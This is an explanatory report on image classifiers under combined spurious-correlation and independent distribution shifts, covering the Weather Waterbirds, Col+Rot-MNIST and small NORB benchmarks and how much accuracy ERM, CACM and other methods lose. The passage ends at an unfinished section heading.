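# Multi-attribute distribution shift: testing classifiers on a spurious correlation and an independent change such as weather together

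## What are a spurious correlation and an independent shift, and what does combining them mean?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "waterbird" or "landbird". It learns from a training set of pictures that are already labeled, and its makers then measure its accuracy on a separate test set. Ordinary machine learning assumes that both sets come from the same probability distribution, meaning that they contain the same sorts of pictures in the same proportions. A distribution shift is a failure of that assumption, and it usually lowers accuracy. In a multi-attribute distribution shift, two or more properties of the pictures change at once between training and test, such as the scenery behind a bird and the weather.

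An attribute is a property of an image that does not determine its label, such as a photograph's background, colour, rotation or weather, or the hospital that produced a medical scan. The parts of the image that do determine the label, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird, are its core features.

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the training data but weakens, vanishes or reverses at test time. A classifier can score well on the training data by relying on the attribute, without learning much about birds. An independent shift is a change at test time in the values of an attribute that is independent of the label in both sets, as when the training pictures were taken in dry weather and the test pictures in rain. Rain doesn't help identify the kind of bird, but it can make the bird harder to recognise. A combined shift, the subject of this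 report, puts a spurious correlation and an independent shift into the same test images.

### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard example of a spurious correlation comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, which includes a pixel-level outline of every bird, and pasted them onto scenes from the Places database. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

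In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class stand in front of the matching scenery. In the validation set, which serves for tuning, and in the test set, each class splits evenly between land and water. Label and background together define four groups, whose sizes Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list in full:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
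| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All images | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56 match Sagawa and colleagues' figures. At test time the backgrounds are balanced but the classes are not. More than three quarters of the birds in every column are landbirds.

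Based on these counts, a rule that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water would be right on 95% of the training images and exactly half of the test images. The test set removes the correlation but does not reverse it. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups, because with the training proportions only about 64 of the 1,284 test waterbirds would have been on land. They also note that most applications would lack a balanced validation set, since the tuning data would be as skewed as the training data.

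### Ordinary training and the worst group

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong one prediction is. Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the sum.

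Average accuracy can hide a failure on such a small group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM, it reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, which raises the score of a classifier that relies on the background. The network had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, but nothing it learned from the exceptions carried over to new birds.

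A worst-group score for ERM, such as the 60.0% figure, is hard to interpret without the training recipe. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, ERM scored 21.3% on the worst group, and after a single pass through the data it scored 6.7%, while average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Chakraborty and colleagues list 76.8% for ERM on the same dataset. Sagawa and colleagues' remedy, group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It reached 84.6% on the worst group under the strong penalty, but it requires a group label for every training image.

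### Several domains and a puzzle about ERM

A second line of research uses several training sets instead of one. A domain is a subset of the data with its own distribution, such as all photographs from one hospital or all digits at one angle of rotation. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes domain generalization, in which a classifier trains on several domains and must then predict well on an unseen one. Unlike in domain adaptation, no data from the test domain are available, not even unlabelled images. Some regularity must therefore hold across all the domains, and methods differ in which regularity they assume. ERM assumes no particular regularity and minimizes the average loss over the pooled domains.

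Waterbirds does not quite fit this mould. All four groups occur in training, and only their proportions change.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets, and found that carefully tuned ERM did as well as the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for models that combine signals such as video and sound, and also reports only marginal gains over ERM. That conclusion slightly understates the gains, since the best method reached 78.2% on diagnosing motor faults, compared with 69.9% for ERM.

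The choice of datasets may partly explain why methods designed for shifted data do no better than a method that ignores the shift. In six of the seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, moving to another domain changes how the images look but probably doesn't affect which label goes with which image. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where a link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next.

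### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this difference into a pair of definitions. They set aside the features that determine the label and look at the rest. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, and let $z$ be a value of such a feature. If $z$ occurs in only one of the two sets, it contributes to diversity shift. If it occurs in both but goes with different labels, it contributes to correlation shift. Writing $\mathcal{S}$ for the values that occur in one set only and $\mathcal{T}$ for the values that occur in both, they measure the two as

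$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either set.

Suppose the task is to tell circles from squares, which are equally common, and the attribute is colour, so the integrals in the formulas become sums. In training, 95% of circles are red and 95% of squares are blue. At test time, half of the circles and half of the squares are red, and the rest are blue. No new colour appears, so $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0. The chance that a red shape is a circle drops from 0.95 to 0.5, and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.45. If 95% of circles were blue and 95% of squares were red at test time, $D_{\text{cor}}$ would be 0.9. Suppose instead that colour and shape are unrelated in both training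 and test data, but half of the test shapes are green, a colour absent from training, and the other half are split evenly between red and blue. Then $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0.25.

Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to guess whether an image and its label come from the training or the test set, and they estimate both quantities from the features the network uses. Most existing datasets had a good deal of one shift and almost none of the other, so in 2021 there were few on which anyone could study a large amount of both. PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, showed mainly diversity shift, and Colored MNIST showed mainly correlation shift. Most of the algorithms beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of dataset. This partly explains the puzzle, because a method that helps with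 only one shift will look mediocre on average.

### Three types of shift

In the same year Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, drew the lines slightly differently. They describe every image by a list of attributes, one of which is the label. The way a given list of attributes gives rise to an image stays the same everywhere; only the frequencies of the lists change. At test time all combinations are equally common. The training set can depart from this in three ways, here with circles and squares in red, blue and green:

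| Type of shift | Training set | Closest term in Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Circles mostly red, squares mostly blue, a third of each green | Correlation shift |
| Low-data drift | Only a handful of red shapes | None |
| Unseen data shift | No red shapes, only blue and green | Diversity shift |

The two vocabularies match only loosely. Wiles and colleagues fix a uniform test set, so their spurious correlations vanish at test time rather than reverse. Ye and colleagues allow any test distribution. Unseen data shift also requires at least two values of the attribute in training, so that a model can learn that the attribute is irrelevant.

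Neither diversity shift nor correlation shift corresponds to low-data drift. If red shapes make up 1% of the training set and half of the test set, and shape and colour are unrelated in both, both formulas give zero. Yet a classifier trained on so few red shapes may well do badly on them. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen data shift as the extreme case of low-data drift, where the training frequency is zero. An independent shift, as defined above, can be either low-data drift or unseen data shift.

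Later work has kept these terms, with variations. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) sorts shifts into diversity and correlation, and relates diversity shift to the older term covariate shift, where the inputs change but their labels do not. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) classifies Waterbirds as "subpopulation shift" and contrasts it with "domain shift".

For the label $y^l$ and one other attribute $y^a$, the joint frequency factors into $p(y^l \mid y^a)\,p(y^a)$. A spurious correlation changes the first factor, while low-data drift and unseen data shift change the second. Wiles and colleagues call these three types building blocks for more complex shifts, but their experiments apply them one at a time. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) later combined them, applying a different shift to each attribute.

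### A formal definition of the combined shift

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) gives the definition that multi-attribute benchmarks use. It covers a family of distributions over a label $Y$, core features $X_c$ and a set of attributes $A$. $P(Y \mid X_c)$ is the same in every distribution, while $P(A \mid Y)$ varies. The training data come from some of these distributions and the test data from another. The goal is a classifier that has the same expected loss on every distribution in the family, with that loss as low as possible. If $A$ contains only one attribute, this is the familiar single-shift problem.

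For a combined shift, $A$ has two parts. Take background and weather. The distribution of backgrounds given the label, $P(A_{\text{background}} \mid Y)$, goes from 95 to 5 in training to an even split at test time. The distribution of weather is the same for both labels, so that $P(A_{\text{weather}} \mid Y) = P(A_{\text{weather}})$ in each set, but it differs between the sets: in Kaur and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, half of the training images and all of the test images carry a weather effect. If the weather also has no connection with the background, then

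$$P(A \mid Y) = P(A_{\text{background}} \mid Y)\;P(A_{\text{weather}}),$$

and an experimenter can change either factor while leaving the other alone.

Besides the combined shift, the definition covers two spurious correlations at once, as in UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. A classifier that stops using one of these shortcuts can still use the other. It can't use weather this way, because weather carries no information about the label.

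The link from core features to label, $P(Y \mid X_c)$, stays fixed in any weather because a gull in fog is still a waterbird. But $X_c$ stands for the bird's real features, not for pixels, and the definition doesn't guarantee that those features remain visible in the image.

### Stacking and mixing

A combined shift stacks the shifts in the same image, such as one that shows a waterbird on land and in the rain. "Several shifts at once" can also describe a different experiment that mixes the shifts across the test set, so that some images have the unusual background and others have the rain.

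*MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies "mixed distribution shifts", in which a single batch of test images contains samples from several distributions. This setting matters for classifiers that keep adjusting their parameters to the unlabelled images they receive, because an adjustment that helps with blur may not help with snow. Fan and colleagues cite a strong method of this kind whose accuracy falls from 71.3% to 65.9% when the shifts are mixed instead of arriving one at a time.

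Mixing images that each have one of the two shifts adds no new difficulty for a classifier that stays fixed after training. If it gets 80% of the rainy images and 60% of the images with unusual backgrounds right, its accuracy on an even mixture is the average, 70%. Its accuracy on stacked images, which have both rain and unusual backgrounds, can't be calculated from those two scores and has to be measured directly.

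*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests classifiers on combined image corruptions. Each training image is either clean or altered in one of six ways, such as blur, inverted colours or a quarter turn. Each test image has two to six of these alterations, in 160 different compositions. The alterations are unrelated to the label, so the test combines shifts without including a spurious correlation.

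## How are the combined-shift benchmarks built?

Kaur and colleagues built three benchmarks by editing existing datasets, each combining a spurious correlation with an independent shift. Weather Waterbirds adds darkness and rain to the Waterbirds images. Col+Rot-MNIST merges two older variants of the MNIST handwritten digits, one coloured and one rotated. The third uses small NORB, a set of images of toys, and changes the lighting and the azimuth, the direction from which the toy is photographed.

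| Setting | Weather Waterbirds | Col+Rot-MNIST | Small NORB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Waterbird or landbird | Digit below 5, or 5 and above | Five categories of toy |
| Spurious attribute | Background | Colour | Lighting |
| Its link to the label in training | 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Its link to the label at test time | None (an even split) | 0.1 (reversed) | None |
| Independent attribute | Weather | Rotation | Azimuth |
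| Its training values | No effect or darkness | 15° and 60° | Vary by domain |
| Its test values | Drizzle | 90° | Unseen in training |
| Added label noise | None | 25% | 5% |
| Network | ResNet-50 | Two-layer perceptron | ResNet-18 |

In all three datasets, the label causes the spurious attribute. Kaur and colleagues call this a causal shift. In Waterbirds, for example, the background was chosen to suit the bird. A label and an attribute can also be correlated for other reasons, such as a hidden factor that influences both, but none of the three image benchmarks covers those cases.

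### Adding weather to Waterbirds

Kaur and colleagues start from the Waterbirds images, in which the birds are already pasted onto their backgrounds, and keep the original split into training, validation and test sets. They add weather with Automold, a software library of artificial weather effects. They darken each training image with probability 0.5, using a darkness coefficient of 0.7, and add rain to every test image, with the rain type set to "drizzle" and the slant to 20. Neither step depends on the bird's class.

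Weather has three values: no effect, darkness and rain. Rain never occurs in the training set, a type of shift that Wiles and colleagues call unseen data shift.

Two backgrounds, two labels and three kinds of weather make twelve cells. The original group sizes give the expected number of images in each:

| Group | Training, no effect | Training, darkness | Training, rain | Test, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
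| Landbirds on land | 1,749 | 1,749 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 92 | 92 | 0 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 28 | 28 | 0 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 528.5 | 528.5 | 0 | 642 |

The training set covers eight cells and the test set covers the other four. The training set has no images of waterbirds or landbirds on land in the rain, but in other weather it has about 3,500 images of landbirds on land and only 56 of waterbirds on land.

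The figure of 28 darkened waterbirds on land is an average over possible builds of the dataset. With 56 independent coin tosses, the standard deviation is 3.7, so about 19 builds in 20 would have between 21 and 35. This assumes one toss per image. If the toss is repeated each time the network trains on the image, all 56 birds will probably appear in both forms during training, and 28 is the expected number of darkened ones in each pass through the data.

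The empty cells also make the two measures of Ye and colleagues misleading if $z$ stands for background and weather together. No value of $z$ then occurs in both sets, so diversity shift takes its maximum value of 1 and correlation shift is 0, as if the link between background and label had not changed. Measured separately, the weather has a diversity shift of 1, and the background has a correlation shift of about 0.35 based on the group counts. Describing a combined shift with these formulas therefore requires applying them to one attribute at a time.

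### What each choice in the recipe does

Darkening is independent of class, so a classifier can't use darkness as a second shortcut. Half of the training images are left unaltered, so the training set has the two values of weather that an unseen data shift requires. A learning method can then compare bright and dark images with the same label and background.

Switching from darkness in training to rain in testing makes the test harder than changing the frequency of darkness would. If every test image were dark instead of rainy, the network would already have trained on about 2,400 images with that effect. With rain, the test measures whether training on dark images helps with rainy ones, which it can do only to the extent that the two effects have something in common.

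Kaur and colleagues define the groups by background and label, as in the original dataset, and leave out the weather. This doesn't affect the test score, because every test image is rainy and including the weather would still give four groups. It does affect training, where including the weather would give eight groups, the smallest two with about 28 images each. Group DRO receives only the four groups, so it can give extra weight to waterbirds on land but not specifically to the darkened ones.

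No version of Waterbirds changes only the weather. Kaur and colleagues test the digits and the toys under each shift separately and then under both together, but they test Waterbirds only in its original and combined versions. The combined version also differs from the original in its training images, half of which are dark. A drop in accuracy from the original to the combined version therefore reflects both the rain at test time and the altered training set, and these results can't separate the two effects.

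### What Automold's effects do to an image

Ujjwal Saxena wrote Automold's effects with driving in mind, because a network that steers a car makes mistakes in conditions it wasn't trained on. Each effect is a short sequence of operations on pixels. The file *weather aug utils*, part of another project, contains functions with the same parameters, and these functions show what the settings 0.7, "drizzle" and 20 mean.

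To darken an image, the code converts it to a colour system with separate values for hue, lightness and saturation, multiplies the lightness by one minus the coefficient, and converts the image back. A coefficient of 0.7 therefore leaves 30% of the original lightness. Every darkened image gets the same treatment, so the training set has no intermediate levels of darkening.

For colours in the darker half of the lightness scale, the code reduces red, green and blue in equal proportion, as dimming a lamp would. Pale colours come out more vivid than they would under a dimmed lamp, because the code lowers their lightness but keeps their saturation value. For example, dimming a pale blue-grey pixel with red, green and blue values of 190, 210 and 230 out of 255 to 30% would give 57, 63 and 69, still a greyish blue. The code gives about 35, 63 and 91, a much stronger blue. This effect will probably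 change pale sky and water more than a dark forest. Darkness is equally common for both classes and both backgrounds, but it may look different on the two backgrounds.

Rain takes several steps:

1. The code divides the number of pixels in the image by 770 to get the number of streaks. An image of 500 by 375 pixels gets 243.
2. It draws each streak at a random position as a light grey line, one pixel wide. For drizzle, the line runs 10 pixels down. The slant is the number of pixels it runs sideways.
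3. It blurs the whole image by replacing each pixel with the average of the 7-by-7 square around it.
4. It multiplies the lightness of the whole image by 0.7.

The slant of 20 in this code is a sideways distance in pixels. A streak runs 20 pixels sideways and 10 pixels down, so it lies about 27 degrees from the horizontal. Twenty is the largest slant the code accepts, so the "drizzle" in the test images looks as if a strong wind were blowing it. The slant is easy to misread as an angle, and Albumentations, a later image library that cites Automold as the reference for its own rain effect, documents its slant as one.

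The streaks are faint. They cover less than 3% of the pixels, and the blur, which is applied after them, spreads each thin line over its surroundings. On a mid-grey surface with a value of 100, a streak starts at 200. The blur lowers its centre to about 114, and the final dimming reduces the streak to 80 and the surface to 70, so the contrast falls from 100 to 10. But the blur and the dimming affect the whole picture, including the bird. Albumentations includes both because, according to its documentation, rainy views are blurry and rainy days are usually shady.

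The simulated rain therefore mostly removes fine detail and moderately darkens the image. The training images are at either 100% or 30% lightness, so a network that handles both may well handle the rain's 70%. But no training image has gone through the 7-by-7 blur, which can smear small features such as a bill or an eye. The simulated effect also may not closely resemble real rain.

Image size also affects how severe the rain is, because the code measures the streaks and the blur in pixels. If someone adds rain to an image 500 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 224 pixels, a common input width for a ResNet-50, the blur spans about 3 pixels of the final image. If they shrink the image first, the blur spans the full 7 pixels, and each streak stretches across nearly a tenth of the picture. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark has to decide which step comes first, since the same settings can produce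 a mild or a severe test.

### Training domains in Waterbirds

Many of the methods that Kaur and colleagues compare require several training domains. The original Waterbirds dataset doesn't define any, so Kaur and colleagues follow earlier work and split the training images by background. One domain has 3,554 images with land backgrounds, of which 1.6% show waterbirds. The other has 1,241 images with water backgrounds, of which 85% show waterbirds. The test set is treated as the unseen domain, though only its weather and its proportions of birds and backgrounds are new.

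The split also affects how often each group appears during training. Kaur and colleagues train for 2,000 steps with 16 images from each domain per step, or 32,000 images per domain in a full run. If the draws are random, about 500 of the land images show a waterbird, about 250 of them darkened, and fewer than a quarter of the land batches contain any waterbird. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but only 0.8% of the images drawn. The share of landbirds on water rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, because the water domain is smaller but contributes as many images as the land domain. So even ERM, which doesn't use domain labels, is trained on group proportions that differ from those in the training set.

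### Coloured and rotated digits

The benchmark groups the ten digits of MNIST into two classes, those below 5 and those 5 or above. PyWhy's *Demo for DoWhy Causal Prediction on MNIST* shows how to load and use the benchmark in DoWhy, a Python library for causal analysis.

The first step is to flip a quarter of the labels at random. A 3 should count as "below 5", but one 3 in four gets the opposite label. Each digit then gets one of two colours according to its label after the flip. In the first training domain, the colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits, and in the second for 80%. In the test domain it agrees for only 10%, so the colour that used to indicate one class now usually indicates the other. Each domain also has its own angle:

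| Domain | Colour agrees with label | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 0.9 | 15° |
| Second training domain | 0.8 | 60° |
| Test domain | 0.1 | 90° |

The flipped labels make colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every domain, and PyWhy gives 75% as the optimal accuracy for all the MNIST variants. A classifier that uses only colour is right 90% of the time in the first training domain and 80% in the second, an average of 85%, but its accuracy falls to 10% at test time.

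Combining the two cues does not help in training either. When colour and shape disagree, colour is more likely to be right, because it is correct 90% of the time in the first domain and 80% in the second, while shape is correct only 75% of the time. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore always follows colour and ignores shape. ERM tends towards this rule, which fails at test time.

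Waterbirds pushes a classifier less strongly towards the spurious feature. The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, but the bird itself, if the classifier can recognise it, matches in all of them. A classifier that relies on the background does so because the background is easier to learn or is sufficient for nearly every image, even though the bird predicts the label more reliably.

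The rotation adds a test of extrapolation. The network is trained on digits rotated by 15 and 60 degrees, then tested on digits rotated by 90 degrees, which is outside the training range. It is a two-layer perceptron with no built-in knowledge of shapes or positions, so it has to learn from the training data that a rotated 7 is still a 7.

According to PyWhy's reference page for the code, *dowhy.causal_prediction.datasets package*, the images measure 14 by 14 pixels, and the coloured versions have two colour channels. The code rotates the digits before colouring them. It also defines a fourth domain with the same colour agreement and angle as the test domain, which the demo uses for validation. The page lists the second training domain's angle as 16 in the combined version, but this is almost certainly a typo, since Kaur and colleagues, the demo and the rotation-only version on the same page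 all give 60.

### Toys under changing light

Small NORB contains images of toys from five categories, photographed under different lighting and from different heights and directions (azimuths). Wiles and colleagues used it to test single shifts, and Kaur and colleagues combine two. Lighting is correlated with category at strengths of 0.9 and 0.95 in the two training domains and uncorrelated with it at test time. The azimuth also changes between domains, but independently of category. Kaur and colleagues describe the test azimuths on their poster as unseen in training.

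They also replace 5% of the labels with wrong ones in every domain, so a classifier that recognises every toy can score about 95%. If the strengths of 0.9 and 0.95 mean shares of images, lighting predicts the label in training at most as reliably as the toy's shape does. Relying on the shortcut also does less damage at test time than it does with the digits. A classifier that used only the lighting would score the same as guessing, which is 20% if the five categories are equally common. On the two-class digits, a classifier that uses colour scores 10%, below the 50% it would get by guessing.

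In small NORB, a third change accompanies the two intended ones. Different domains contain different individual toys, so the core features also vary between domains. A classifier may therefore be tested on a new truck as well as a new viewing direction. Kaur and colleagues treat this as a link between the domain and the core features, which is absent from the digits. They use it to explain why making comparisons within each domain helps their method more on the toys than on the digits. A loss of accuracy on small NORB may thus come partly from the new toys, and not only from the two intended shifts.

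### Fixed within a domain or varying inside it

In Col+Rot-MNIST, all the digits in one domain have the same angle, but both colours occur. In weather Waterbirds, all the images in one domain have the same background, which is the spurious attribute, but the weather varies from image to image. The two designs are nearly opposite for a method that compares domains, because the domain labels indicate which digits share an angle but not the colour of each digit, while for the bird images they indicate the background but not the weather.

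For the digits, the angle is constant within each domain, so colour and angle are unrelated there. In the pooled training set, the angle alone still carries no information about the label, but it does indicate how reliable the colour is, because colour and label agree 90% of the time at 15 degrees and 80% at 60 degrees. The earlier formula for the combined shift, which splits the distribution of the attributes given the label into one factor per attribute, therefore holds in every domain but not in the pooled data. Any comparison between the two training domains changes both the angle and the strength of the colour cue.

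Weather Waterbirds avoids this because a coin toss decides each image's weather, independently of both background and class. Every combination of bird type and background is expected to contain equal numbers of bright and dark images, so a learning method can isolate the effect of darkness by comparing images that share a bird type and background. This comparison requires labels for which images are dark, and the two background domains don't provide them. In an additional experiment, Kaur and colleagues therefore split the training set into four domains, one for each pairing of background and weather.

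## How much accuracy is lost when the two shifts are combined?

Adding weather to Waterbirds cuts the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) from 66.0% to 37.0%. ERM loses much less accuracy from the second shift on the other two benchmarks: 5.7 percentage points when the coloured digits are also rotated, and 1.5 when the azimuth of the toys also changes. All these figures come from one 2022 experiment, which Kaur and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. They compared 15 existing methods, including ERM, with their own method, CACM, which adapts its training rule to how each attribute relates to the label.

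For each method, they drew 20 random sets of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. They used three random seeds for each set, which makes 60 networks per method for each version of a dataset. They chose among the sets by accuracy on validation data that resemble the test data.

The 20-draw search comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who don't regard this way of choosing as valid benchmarking because it requires data from a domain that is supposed to be unseen. Choosing this way can also favour some methods over others. One of the 15 methods is IRM, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz switched from ordinary validation data to test-like data on coloured digits, ERM rose from 52.0% to 58.5% and IRM from 51.8% to 70.2%,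 averaged over three test domains. Kaur and colleagues' scores are therefore probably higher than someone would get without rainy images to tune on, by an amount that varies between methods.

### Waterbirds with and without weather

The table gives worst-group accuracy for CACM and three of the existing methods. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. MLDG simulates a shift to a new domain during training by updating the network on some domains and testing it on another.

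| Method | Original Waterbirds | With weather | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACM | 84.5% | 70.5% | 14.0 |
| Mixup | 74.2% | 64.7% | 9.5 |
| MLDG | 70.8% | 34.5% | 36.3 |
| ERM | 66.0% | 37.0% | 29.0 |

ERM's 29-point loss is too large to be due to chance. The smallest groups in the test set have 642 images, so one network's accuracy on such a group has a standard error of about 2 points. Accuracy also varies between training runs. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares methods on data with rare groups, reports a spread of 4.7 points for ERM on the original dataset, far less than 29. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, as its small size in the training set suggests, ERM went from misclassifying about 218 of the 642 birds to about 404.

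CACM has the highest accuracy in both columns, but not the smallest drop between them. Its lead over Mixup shrinks from 10.3 points to 5.8 when the weather also changes, while its lead over ERM grows from 18.5 to 33.5. Whether CACM handles the combination especially well therefore depends on which method it is compared with.

### How the ranking changes

Adding weather also changes the ranking of the existing methods. For the 15 existing methods, the rank correlation between the two Waterbirds columns is about 0.61, where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A method's score on the original dataset therefore partly predicts its score with weather, but the prediction is unreliable for individual methods. MLDG drops from fifth place to last, while Mixup ranks first among the existing methods in both columns.

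With both shifts, Mixup is the most accurate of the existing methods on Waterbirds but the least accurate on the toy images of small NORB, where it scores 57.1%, 6.9 points below ERM. The Waterbirds results alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method for small NORB.

The ranking of methods may change under the combined shift partly because the scores are unstable, and not only because the combined shift reveals weaknesses that a single shift hides. An additional experiment by Kaur and colleagues suggests such instability. They ran the combined Waterbirds test with four training domains, split by weather as well as background. MLDG rose from 34.5% to 43.6%, slightly ahead of ERM at 43.0%, and Mixup fell from 64.7% to 50.3%. The rank correlation between the two runs of the combined test is about 0.47, lower than the correlation between the original test and the combined one.

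With so few methods, neither correlation is precise. A rough 95% interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, too wide to establish that 0.47 is really lower. Some reshuffling is also expected, because many of the methods use the domain labels, which the additional experiment changed. But ERM's score moved by 6 points even though it doesn't use those labels. Its training mix of birds, backgrounds and weather should also be the same under both splits if every domain contributes equally, because half of the images still have land backgrounds and half are still dark. The change in its score could come from a different number of images per training step, or from chance.

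The additional experiment lists CACM's accuracy on the combined test as 84.5%, but the main results give 70.5%. A copying error seems likely, since 84.5% is exactly CACM's score on the original dataset. If the higher figure were correct, the weather would not have reduced CACM's accuracy at all.

### How strong are the existing methods' scores?

Other researchers report much higher accuracy for the same methods on the original Waterbirds. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), whose Waterbirds setup Kaur and colleagues follow, reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% for group DRO, 79.8% for CORAL, which aligns the statistics of the features across domains, and 75.6% for IRM. All three are above the 74.2% that the best existing method reached in Kaur and colleagues' experiment. Group DRO also scores higher than CACM, as does giving small groups more weight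 in the loss, which reaches 88.0%. *Change is Hard* reports lower scores for group DRO (78.6%) and IRM (74.5%), but both exceed 74.2%.

ERM's scores are fairly close in the three comparisons, at 66.0%, 63.7% and 69.1%. Mixup's scores vary more. It gets 74.2% in Kaur and colleagues' experiment and 78.2% in *Change is Hard*, but a plain version gets 56.2%, below ERM, in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*.

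The same instability appears on coloured digits without rotation. Like Kaur and colleagues, Ye and colleagues searched over 20 random settings, repeated the search three times and selected on test-like data, so the two sets of results should be close. Besides ERM and IRM, the table includes VREx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, and MMD, which makes features similar across domains.

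| Method | Kaur and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | *Invariant Risk Minimization* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 29.9% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 60.2% | 66.9% |
| VREx | 30.3% | 56.3% | Not tested |
| MMD | 29.7% | 50.7% | Not tested |

VREx nearly doubles ERM's score in one experiment but appears not to help in another with nearly the same protocol. Its scores in the two experiments differ by 26 points, almost as much as ERM loses when weather is added to Waterbirds.

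ERM's drop in accuracy on Waterbirds is the best supported of these results, because several research groups agree on its accuracy before the shifts are combined. The evidence that existing methods in general fail under the combination is weaker. The experiment doesn't show whether a version of group DRO that starts at 90.6% would lose as much accuracy as ERM or much less.

Some newer evidence suggests that a high score on the original dataset may not hold when the test data changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mix of species within the rarest group of Waterbirds at test time, and finds that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods drops notably. However, this change affects the birds themselves, so it is a different kind of second shift from rain.

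### Scores below chance

On the two-class digits, ERM's accuracy falls from 30.9% with the colour shift alone to 25.2% with both shifts. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, because the link between colour and label reverses at test time.

A simple model shows how far ERM relies on colour. Suppose a classifier follows colour on a share $s$ of the images, chosen at random, and follows the shape of the digit on the rest, which it reads perfectly. Colour is right on 10% of the test images and shape on 75%, so the accuracy in percent is

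$$10s + 75(1-s).$$

Setting this equal to 30.9 gives $s \approx 0.68$, so ERM behaves roughly as if it followed colour on two thirds of the images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports 17.1% for ERM, which corresponds to a share of 89%. Selecting on test-like data may explain part of the gap, since it favours settings that rely less on colour.

Improvements are also hard to interpret when the baseline is below chance. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment on coloured digits, IRM's accuracy of 50.0% is 19.1 points higher than ERM's but no better than random guessing, so IRM may have stopped using colour without learning to use shape.

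This bears on a statement that needs correcting. Kaur and colleagues write that every method does worst when both shifts are present. On the digits that isn't true of four of the 15 existing methods, which score higher with both shifts than with colour alone:

- IB-ERM, which adds to ERM a limit on how much information the features carry
- DANN, which trains a second network to tell the domains apart and adjusts the features until it fails
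- CDANN, which does the same within each class
- C-MMD, which applies MMD within each class

In these exceptions, rotation may have raised the score by disrupting the classifier's use of colour rather than by making the task easier. When a classifier scores well below 50%, any such disruption pushes its score up towards 50%, even if it gets no better at recognising digits. The disruption could happen during training, when the two domains differ in angle as well as in the reliability of colour, or at test time, when every digit appears at an unfamiliar angle. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish either effect from a real gain in the use of shape.

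The toys don't have this problem, because their lighting cue doesn't reverse and all the scores quoted here are far above the 20% expected from guessing.

### Do the two losses add up?

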